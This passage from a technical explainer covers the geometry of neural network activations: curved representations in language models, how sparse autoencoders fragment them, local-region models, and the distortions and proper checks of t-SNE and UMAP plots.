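The researchers moved the encoder's vector from one car position to another in 20 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the predicted car rolled smoothly up the hill. On the straight path, it became blurred or appeared in several places, then jumped to its destination. According to Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, some straight paths also cross another part of the curve, and the car then jumps to the position represented there. This can happen because the curve folds back on itself, so that frames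 at the left wall and at the goal have neighbouring vectors despite being at opposite ends of the track.

Distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the output curve, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. But Wurgaft and colleagues calculated the "output" in this comparison from the encoder vector's distances to the average vector for each position. The agreement is partly a result of that calculation, so the predicted images are better evidence.

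### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

A smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days of the week is mostly interpolation. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the arcs between the days have any meaning in the model. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", moved the day's activation around the ring at layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B, and measured the response at layer 28. The response barely changed near each day and changed rapidly between days. The seven zones where the model was least sensitive to small changes, one for each day, extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. Other experiments had found the same pattern of plateaus and boundaries between unrelated prompts.

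The arcs between neighbouring days might represent the time of day, with Monday evening closer to Tuesday. Engels and colleagues had reported such shifts. Gupta and colleagues found them too, but the shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases that have nothing to do with time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. When the model had to complete "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation along the ring hardly changed the predicted hour. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

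Gupta and colleagues also collected 49,678 passages of web text that ended in the name of a day. The activations formed seven clusters, with none between them. Context shifted all seven clusters together but didn't rotate them around the ring.

The choice of layer probably explains why these results differ from the smooth ones of Wurgaft and colleagues. Steering at layer 28, near the output, also gave a smoother response in this study. The curve at that depth may describe how the model divides probability among possible answers more than how it represents a day.

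Character counts are a better candidate for a continuous curve. Probes for the count in Haiku were typically off by five characters, so the activations for neighbouring counts must overlap heavily.

### How sparse autoencoders split a curve

The strengths of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary vectors can't be negative. Three vectors 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point on a circle exactly, with at most two active at a time. If only one may be active, three vectors capture 71% of the squared length, seven capture 94% and twenty capture 99%. A strong preference for sparsity therefore favours many vectors that each cover a short arc.

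Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

- Capture: a small, fixed group of vectors spans the whole curve.
- Shattering: separate vectors cover separate pieces.
- Dilution: many vectors cover overlapping pieces, and no small group is enough.

Five kinds of autoencoder trained on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B mostly showed dilution, meaning that they used many more vectors to reconstruct a curve than its linear span has dimensions. In the case of calendar years, some vectors responded to the last digit and so became active every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

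Labels for individual vectors can hide the larger pattern. Goodfire gives the example of a curve of words that rhyme, more or less closely, with "-ore". An autoencoder spread it over 23 vectors, and none of their automatic labels, which include words beginning with "Hor", statistical correlation and the sides of triangles, mentions rhyme. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* similarly reports that automatic labels often miss a vector's role in counting characters.

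Splitting a curve into fragments doesn't destroy its information. In Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found ten dictionary vectors that each covered a range of counts, such as 35 to 55. Together, these vectors closely reproduced the 150 average activations, with slight kinks. Gurnee and colleagues treat the curve and the fragments as equivalent descriptions, but say the fragments impose a "complexity tax" on anyone trying to understand the model.

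Analysts can also try to regroup the pieces. Bhalla and colleagues grouped vectors by whether they were active together more or less often than expected, given how often each was active. This recovered known groups for temperature and colour and a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Grouping by cosine similarity, which Engels and colleagues had used, failed in Bhalla and colleagues' comparison, but that comparison covered only three concepts with three vectors each. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* still recommends autoencoders as a useful tool for breaking down activations.

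### Is a curve still linear?

Part of the dispute is over what "linear" means. Engels and colleagues call their circles linear in the sense that they lie in a small flat subspace, and non-linear in the sense that this subspace has more than one dimension. Goodfire acknowledges that some definitions of "linear" allow curves, but uses the word for the narrower idea that each concept is a direction and its intensity is the length along that direction.

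The practical question is what a linear probe can read. On a flat circle, every probe gives a reading of the form

A cos θ + B sin θ + C,

which rises once and falls once per turn. With a cut-off, it can pick out any single arc, such as Wednesday or the weekend. It can't pick out Monday, Wednesday and Friday together, and no probe rises steadily all the way round. A curve that also bends into further dimensions allows finer readings, so a linear probe may read it well without revealing its shape.

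The argument for treating curves as the basic unit is that the model often works with position along the curve, as Haiku does when deciding where to break lines. But much of this work doesn't require the curve, which favors flat subspaces. For example, Gurnee and colleagues changed Haiku's count by swapping averages within a flat six-dimensional subspace. A few cases fit neither account, such as a recurrent network listed by Lee and colleagues that stores token positions in concentric layers, like an onion.

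The geometry may also differ between concepts within the same model. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examined MolmoBot, which controls a robot arm from camera images and instructions. The gripper's position occupied a nearly flat three-dimensional subspace, from which a linear probe recovered it with an R² of 0.92. The wrist's angle formed an open arc instead of a circle, because the joint can't turn all the way round. The model represented distance to the target, a single number, along two nearly perpendicular directions, one for distances below 15 centimetres and one for larger distances.

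### Describing activations by local regions

Another approach is to cover a curved set with many small flat patches. Shafran and colleagues did this with a mixture of factor analysers, a statistical model that approximates each activation as

x ≈ μ_k + W_k z.

Here μ_k is the centre of region k, the columns of W_k are a few directions along which activations in that region vary, and z gives the position along those directions. Each region has its own directions, while a sparse autoencoder uses the same dictionary of directions for every region. The researchers fitted 1,000 to 32,000 regions, with ten directions each, to 100 million activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

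Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National". Others were broad, such as one for film genres, where the directions separated fantasy from detective stories. Concepts often spanned several regions. Of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

Shafran and colleagues judged 96% of the content of these descriptions interpretable, compared with 29% for sparse autoencoders, but they used different criteria for the two. For autoencoders, a language model checked whether a vector's existing label fitted the text. For positions within a region, people judged whether the nearest activations had something in common.

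Tests that change the model's answers make a fairer comparison. In one test, each method was used to find the part of an activation that encodes a fact about a city, such as its continent, so that replacing this part would change only that fact. In a multiple-choice task, the methods were used to look for the part that indicates the right answer. DAS is a supervised method that learns a flat subspace for each task.

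| Model and task | Sparse autoencoder | Local regions | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, continent | 71.7% | 85.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, country | 56.1% | 60.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, multiple choice | 64.9% | 80.2% | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, continent | 70.6% | 81.6% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 65.6% | 70.5% | 91.7% |

Using only the centres of the regions left the continent result in Gemma unchanged but reduced multiple-choice accuracy from 80% to 39%. The region an activation is in therefore contains a lot of information about the city, but the pointer to the right answer depends on the activation's position within the region.

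For steering, they moved activations part of the way towards a region's centre. This is a straight path to a fixed location, whereas adding a steering vector moves every activation by the same amount in the same direction. Moving towards the centre worked better in most settings than autoencoder vectors or difference-in-means vectors, and in Gemma it roughly doubled the median score for fluent text on the intended topic. ReFT-r1, which learns a single steering vector for each concept from labelled examples, did better still, as did naming the concept in the prompt.

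## t-SNE and UMAP plots of activations

A two-dimensional projection can't show all the bends of a curve that twists through six dimensions, or separate twenty clusters that differ in twenty directions. For such data, researchers often use t-SNE or UMAP instead of PCA. Both methods draw each activation as a dot, then move the dots until activations that were close in the original space are close in the picture. The plots often show clearly separated clusters where PCA shows a single blob. These clusters may reflect real groups, but you can learn very little about the data from the width of the gaps between them.

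### How t-SNE places the dots

van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, introduced the method as an improvement on an earlier one called stochastic neighbour embedding. It has five steps:

1. Convert distances into probabilities. For each activation x_i, place a bell curve of width σ_i around it and give every other activation x_j the probability

   p_{j|i} = exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−‖x_i − x_k‖² / 2σ_i²),

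   where the sum runs over all activations except x_i. Near neighbours get high probabilities.
2. Choose the widths. The user sets one number, the perplexity, and the program adjusts each σ_i until 2^H equals it, where H = −Σ p_{j|i} log₂ p_{j|i} is the entropy of the probabilities. If k neighbours had equal probabilities and all others had none, 2^H would be k, so perplexity is roughly the number of neighbours that count.
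3. Make the probabilities symmetric: p_ij = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j}) / 2n, for n activations. All the p_ij together sum to 1.
4. Define similarities between the dots y_i and y_j on the page: q_ij = (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²)⁻¹, divided by the sum of this quantity over all pairs.
5. Move the dots to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij) by gradient descent. The gradient for dot i is

   4 Σ_j (p_ij − q_ij)(y_i − y_j) / (1 + ‖y_i − y_j‖²).

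   Two dots attract each other if p_ij is larger than q_ij and repel each other if it is smaller.

Suppose an activation has three others at squared distances 1, 4 and 9, and the perplexity is 2. t-SNE sets σ to about 1.15, which gives the three probabilities of 72.8%, 23.6% and 3.6%. If all three distances were ten times as long, σ would be ten times as large and the probabilities would be the same. A tight cluster and a loose one can therefore look equally dense in the plot.

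The formula in step 4 addresses the crowding problem. On a page, at most six dots can lie at distance 1 from a given dot while staying at least 1 apart. In hundreds of dimensions, an activation can have thousands of neighbours arranged like this. Plotting them all at the right distance would squash them together in the middle. The function 1/(1 + r²) falls much more slowly than a bell curve, so moderately dissimilar activations can be placed far apart on the page. The bell curve exp(−r²) falls to one hundredth of its maximum at a distance of 2.1, while 1/(1 + r²) does so at 9.9.

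### Settings that change the picture

At low perplexity, t-SNE responds to very small groups and can break even a random cloud into clumps. High perplexity can blur small clusters. For instance, an activation in a cluster of ten has only nine neighbours in that cluster. If the perplexity is 30 and the 1,000 activations outside the cluster are all equally far away, t-SNE has to assign them at least 16% of that activation's neighbour probability.

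The starting layout matters because the divergence has many local minima, and gradient descent stops at one near where it began. From random positions, two halves of a cluster can end up on opposite sides of the plot with other clusters between them. Many current programs start from the first two principal components, which makes the large-scale arrangement more likely to reflect the data.

Most programs also use early exaggeration, which multiplies every p_ij by a constant, often 12, for the first few hundred steps. This strengthens the attraction between neighbours, so clusters contract and can move past one another before spreading out again. Cai and Ma proved in 2022 that this phase is asymptotically equivalent to spectral clustering, a standard method for finding clusters in a graph, so a t-SNE plot is partly the output of a clustering algorithm.

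UMAP starts from a graph that joins each activation to its nearest neighbours, 15 by default. The link from activation i to a neighbour at distance r has weight exp(−(r − ρ_i)/σ_i), where ρ_i is the distance to its nearest neighbour and σ_i is a scaling factor for that activation. de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, explain that UMAP differs from t-SNE mainly in its stronger attraction between neighbours, which produces more compact clusters with wider gaps. The different link weights matter little. Programs also use different default starting layouts, which may account for some of the differences between a t-SNE plot and a UMAP plot.

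de Bodt and colleagues compared several methods on 485,859 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each of which a language model had turned into a vector of 768 numbers. The table shows the share of each paragraph's ten nearest neighbours that were still among its ten nearest on the page, and the correlation between original distances and distances on the page. Multidimensional scaling (MDS) is a method that tries to preserve all the distances.

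| Method | Neighbours kept | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0% | 0.32 |
| MDS | 0% | 0.63 |
| t-SNE | 26% | 0.27 |
| UMAP | 8% | 0.23 |

Random placement would keep about 0.002% of the neighbours, so even UMAP's 8% is thousands of times better than chance. The t-SNE and UMAP plots had recognisable regions for topics such as video games and mathematics, while the PCA and MDS plots were fuzzy. But on the t-SNE plot, the ten dots nearest to a paragraph's dot typically include only three of its ten true neighbours.

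### An atlas of an image network

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) used UMAP to map activations from InceptionV1, an image classifier. They ran a million photographs through the network and saved one activation from each, taken at a random position in the image. They used UMAP to plot these activations in two dimensions, then divided the plot into a grid and averaged the original activations in each cell. For each average, they used optimisation to generate an image that would produce a similar activation. They also estimated which class the average activation supported most.

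The atlas of a middle layer has animal heads in one corner, with fur, legs, bare ground, beaches and open water below them. Text, people and fruit have their own regions. Comparing atlases across layers suggests how the network combines concepts. For example, the atlas of a middle layer has separate areas for sand and water, which both support the class "sandbar", and the atlas of a later layer has an area that contains sand and water together.

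The atlas also helped the researchers predict a mistake the network would make. When they compared the activations behind "grey whale" and "great white shark", they found one that seemed to respond both to a shark's teeth and pink mouth and to the red stitching on a baseball. They pasted a small picture of a baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network classified it as a great white shark. They then tested ten patches for each of several such pairs of classes, on 1,000 images per pair, and compared them with a patch of random noise. The patches produced the intended wrong answer in about two images in five, or one in two when the researchers chose the best corner and size for each image.

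This test supports the claim about the shared detector because it measures the network's output and doesn't rely on the layout. The layout also contributed little to this discovery, because t-SNE set only the vertical positions in the comparison plots. The horizontal position of each activation showed how much more it supported one class than the other.

The arrangement of the full atlas has less support. Carter and colleagues traced paths across it, for example from water to beach to rocky cliffs, but caution that they drew these paths on the two-dimensional layout and don't know what they look like in the original space. They found that 100,000 activations were often enough for an atlas, and that clustering the activations directly produced images they found harder to interpret. The settings and grid size also affect the result. UMAP may place quite different activations in the same cell,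 and their average may then be unlike any activation the network produces.

### Clusters in the data and clusters in the plot

t-SNE comes with a guarantee for some clustered data, which Arora, Hu and Kothari proved in 2018 and Linderman and Steinerberger proved in a related form in 2019. Saidi, Hickok and colleagues (2025), in *EmbedOR*, summarise the conditions. All distances within clusters must be close to one value, and all distances between clusters must be much larger than that value. With suitable settings, t-SNE will then show the clusters.

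The guarantee predicts what a plot will show from the structure of the data, but someone looking at a plot needs to infer the structure of the data from it. Many datasets also don't meet the conditions. Long or curved clusters fail the first condition, and t-SNE and UMAP sometimes split connected data into pieces. de Bodt and colleagues show this with cells from lab-grown brain tissue that developed over 120 days. The data had a strong continuous trend with age, but UMAP and especially t-SNE emphasised separate clusters. A curve of activations, such as the one for character counts, could similarly appear as a row of separate clusters.

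### Why a constant disappears

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show that t-SNE plots can't reveal how strongly the data are clustered. Their argument starts by adding the same constant C to every squared distance in the data. The numerator of p_{j|i} becomes

exp(−(‖x_i − x_j‖² + C) / 2σ_i²) = exp(−C / 2σ_i²) × exp(−‖x_i − x_j‖² / 2σ_i²).

The numerator and every term in the denominator gain the same factor, exp(−C / 2σ_i²), which cancels. The probabilities are therefore unchanged for any width, so the perplexity setting selects the same widths and every p_ij stays the same. The rest of the algorithm uses only the p_ij, so the same starting layout produces the same plot.

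We can always construct data with these larger distances by giving each activation its own extra coordinate, equal to √(C/2) for that activation and 0 for all others. Any two activations then differ in two of the new coordinates, which adds C/2 + C/2 = C to their squared distance.

The silhouette score measures how far apart clusters are relative to their spread. For one point, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is (b − a) divided by the larger of a and b, averaged over all points. It is at most 1, and a score near 0 means that the clusters are barely separated. For example, if all distances are 1 within clusters and 2 between them, the score is 0.5.

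| Constant added (C) | Distance within clusters | Distance between clusters | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 3.74 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 10.05 | 10.20 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 31.64 | 31.69 | 0.0015 |

All four datasets give the same t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues prove that for any dataset with a positive score, there are others that give the same plot but have scores as close to zero as one likes. They built one for a set of 2,638 blood cells, and its plot was almost indistinguishable from the original.

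UMAP behaves similarly, but its weights subtract the distance to the nearest neighbour, so they stay the same if a constant is added to every distance rather than to every squared distance. Adding a large constant C to every squared distance changes a distance r to √(r² + C), which is approximately √C + r²/(2√C). UMAP removes the constant √C and rescales the rest, so it lays out the data roughly as if the original distances had been squared. In the blood cell example, UMAP produced similar clusters for the impostor but placed them differently.

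### Noise acts like a constant

Independent noise in many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance between points. If each of 2,048 coordinates has noise with a standard deviation of 1, the amount is about 4,096, give or take 128. t-SNE cancels the constant 4,096, so only the variation around it affects the plot. If two clusters have centres 20 apart, squared distances are about 400 larger between points in different clusters than between points in the same cluster. This difference is well above the variation, so most of a point's nearest neighbours come from its own cluster, even though the silhouette score is only 0.045.

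Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that exaggerating differences in distance can be useful for filtering out noise. They sampled two Gaussian clusters in 250 to 4,000 dimensions, and the plots looked much the same even though the distances between points became nearly equal as the dimension increased. A plot with a wide gap exaggerates the difference in distance but may correctly show that there are two groups.

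In high dimensions, a low silhouette score is also poor evidence that there are no clusters. When the centres are 6 apart instead of 20, the score is 0.004, but splitting the activations at the midpoint of the line between the centres still puts nearly all of them in the correct cluster.

Many analysts reduce the data to about 50 principal components before running t-SNE. This can remove much of the noise, and the exact cancellation no longer holds. But in tests on two Gaussian clusters in 100 dimensions, Bergam and colleagues still found datasets with very different degrees of clustering that produced similar plots after this step.

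### Almost equal distances can give any plot

Multiplying all distances by a constant doesn't change the plot either, because the widths σ_i adjust. For example, dividing the squared distances in the C = 100 dataset by 101 makes them 1 within clusters and 1.03 between them. The same two operations work for any dataset, so every plot t-SNE can produce also comes from a dataset whose squared distances are all as close to 1 as we like.

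Two datasets with nearly the same distances can therefore have very different plots. Bergam and colleagues showed this by changing the squared distances between 200 equally spaced points by at most 1%. The changes produced markedly different t-SNE plots, and UMAP was also very unstable on the same data.

The researchers designed these changes to fit together across 19,900 pairs of points, so random measurement error is unlikely to produce such an elaborate picture. But many high-dimensional datasets are close to this unstable case because their distances are concentrated, meaning nearly equal. Small systematic effects, such as prompt length or formatting, could therefore determine which islands appear.

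### One added point can hide two clusters

A single extra point can also make t-SNE hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated them. After they added one point at the average of all the others, the t-SNE plot no longer showed two separate clusters, while the PCA plot barely changed.

The added point is an extreme hub. Its squared distance to any other point is about 2,000, while two ordinary points are about 4,000 apart, so it is everyone's nearest neighbour. A rough calculation for clusters 10 apart and a perplexity of 30 shows where each point's probability goes, before symmetrising:

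| | Own cluster | Other cluster | Added point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added point | 88% | 12% | – |
| With the added point | 26% | 20% | 54% |

The added point takes more than half the probability, so the program has to widen the bell curves to reach a perplexity of 30. This nearly removes the preference for points in the same cluster. At a perplexity of 1, the added point takes all the probability. Bergam and colleagues prove that t-SNE then can't distinguish certain data with a silhouette score of 0.42 from data with no clusters.

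Adding the average activation to the data to mark it on a t-SNE or UMAP plot could distort the plot. The distortion would be smaller if the activations varied mainly along a few directions, because most of them would then have neighbours closer than the average activation. One added point affected UMAP less than t-SNE, though several added points could still distort UMAP's clusters.

The effect also appeared in real text data, a set of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, represented by 1,024-dimensional vectors from the language model RoBERTa. Adding 220 points between the groups could halve the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot.

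### Outliers move back into the crowd

t-SNE has the opposite problem with outliers, which it can't show at their true distance. Bergam and colleagues measure an outlier by the gap between it and the other points, divided by the largest distance among those others (or by 1, if that distance is smaller). In a finished t-SNE plot with many points, this ratio can't be much above 3.27, however extreme the outlier is in the data. In their experiments it rarely exceeded 0.2.

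The limit comes from a mismatch between steps 1 and 4 of the algorithm. The probabilities p_{j|i} sum to 1 for every activation, even a remote one, so an outlier's total share of the p_ij is at least 1/(2n). In the plot, a dot's share of the q_ij shrinks roughly with the square of its distance from the rest. If the dot is too far away, its q_ij are too small to match its p_ij, and gradient descent moves it closer.

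t-SNE and UMAP can hide outliers. In a sample of 5,050 card transactions that included 50 frauds, PCA kept most of the frauds apart, while t-SNE mixed them with ordinary transactions. UMAP tends to put outliers inside clusters, whereas t-SNE often leaves them at the edge. In language models, tokens with massive activations can dominate a PCA plot but may look like an ordinary small group in a t-SNE plot, so their norms have to be checked separately.

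### No method can preserve all neighbours

Some of these failures are specific to t-SNE, but every two-dimensional plot has limits. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) represents the data as a graph that links neighbours. A plot preserves the graph if all linked pairs are closer than some distance r and all other pairs are at least αr apart. With α = 1, every linked pair is closer than every unlinked pair. Smaller values of α allow some unlinked pairs to be closer than some linked ones.

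This is difficult when one activation, a hub, is linked to many others that aren't linked to one another. In the plot, those others must all lie within r of the hub but at least r apart, and only five can fit. Even with α = 0.1, at most 441 can fit. The problem arises in practice because some activations appear in many hundreds of nearest-neighbour lists.

The main theorem covers graphs in general. For n > 82 points, all but a tiny fraction of possible graphs need a space whose dimension is at least

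(ln n − 2 ln 2) / (2 ln(8/α)).

The number of dimensions needed grows with n, so no fixed number is enough for most large graphs. Similar results hold for graphs in which every point has the same small number of neighbours, and for graphs with strong clusters.

The formula is weaker in practice than this conclusion suggests. It uses the doubling dimension, which depends on how many balls of half the radius are needed to cover a ball and equals 3 for a flat page. With α = 1, the formula exceeds 3, and so rules out an accurate plot on a page, only for more than 4 × 8⁶ points, or about a million. It doesn't rule out an accurate plot of 10,000 activations.

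An older theorem by Reiterman and others, which Snoeck and colleagues cite, gives a much stronger limit for ordinary Euclidean space. With α = 1, almost all graphs on n points need about n/15 dimensions, or more than 600 for 10,000 points. But both theorems count all possible graphs equally, and in a typical graph half of all pairs are neighbours. Graphs from real activations are far more regular, so finding out how much a plot loses requires measurements on real data.

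### The dispute over cell plots

Biologists have made the most thorough measurements of how much t-SNE and UMAP distort data, using datasets that record the activity of thousands of genes in each cell. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after reduction to two dimensions with t-SNE or UMAP. The average Jaccard distance, which is the share of the combined neighbours that don't appear in both lists, was consistently above 0.7. This means that the two lists had fewer than 14 cells in common on average.

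The plots preserved larger distances no better. Chari and Pachter ranked cell types by how close they were to one another, and the rankings in the plots had a correlation of at most 0.4 with the original rankings. Within small groups of cells, including groups whose cells were originally equally far apart, the plots increased the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest by a factor of 4 to 200.

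They also fitted a UMAP to real cells and used it to place new points drawn from a uniform distribution. The new points took on a structure like that of the cells, although the uniform distribution had no such structure. An analyst who places activations from new prompts on an existing UMAP could likewise mistake structure from the original data for structure in the new activations.

Chari and Pachter concluded that t-SNE and UMAP plots are counterproductive for exploring data. In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) replied that some of the key measures in this criticism test only whether distances are preserved, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to do. They instead checked whether a cell's neighbours in the plot belong to the same cell type. Across three datasets, the type matched more than 90% of the time for t-SNE and UMAP, compared with less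 than 62% for PCA. Fewer than 40% of a cell's original neighbours were still its neighbours in the plot, so most of its neighbours there were different cells of the same type.

The cell type labels in these datasets came from earlier clustering of the same data, so the test could favour methods that emphasise clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore repeated the test on simulated cells whose types they knew, and reached the same conclusion.

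The added-constant result fits this defence. Adding C to every squared distance doesn't change which of two neighbours is closer, so a method designed to preserve neighbours should draw the impostor the same way. The defence applies only to the grouping of nearby dots, not to the gaps between islands or the islands' sizes and arrangement.

Both sides agree that the plots distort distances and are unsuitable for further calculations, but not on whether they help people form hypotheses. Lause and colleagues think they do, provided the analyst then tests each hypothesis on the original data. The baseball patch in the activation atlas work is a good example of this approach.

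### Checks for a t-SNE or UMAP plot

The easiest check is to repeat the plot with different settings. Plots at perplexities of 10, 30 and 100 would show whether an island depends on one setting. The analyst should also try several random starting layouts. When the program starts from principal components instead, changing the random seed has little effect, so agreement between those runs is weak evidence.

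It helps to compare a t-SNE or UMAP plot with a PCA plot of the same activations. If two clusters are also separate in the PCA plot, the separation is real, because projection can't increase the distance between points. Clusters that overlap in the PCA plot may still be separate in the original space.

Neighbour overlap, the measure used in the Wikipedia comparison, shows how much local structure the plot preserves. For k neighbours among n points, the overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1). Colouring each dot by its overlap shows which regions are unreliable. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* describes a software package for inspecting distortion within a plot.

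When an expected cluster is missing, the cause may be the data, the settings or the layout. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) distinguishes these causes by measuring the neighbour graph before the points are laid out. Its precision score is the share of a point's link weight that goes to points with the same label. Its recall score measures how much of the group with that label the point is linked to. If precision is low at every perplexity, the labels don't match the neighbourhoods and no layout of that graph will show them clearly. If both scores are high but the plot shows no clusters, the layout is the cause.

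A test for clusters should use the original activations, because a clustering algorithm run on the plot would also pick up the plot's distortions. One such test is to find clusters using half of the texts, then project the activations from the other half onto the line through two cluster centres. A separation that came from chance will disappear in the second half, as it does with held-out data in PCA.

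A final check is to run the same method with the same settings on data shuffled one coordinate at a time, as in the null baseline for PCA. Any islands that remain must come from single coordinates or from the plotting method. Random points with the same mean and covariance as the activations make a stricter comparison, because they keep the correlations but have no clusters. If a plot of these points has similar islands, the islands in the real plot aren't evidence of groups in the activations.
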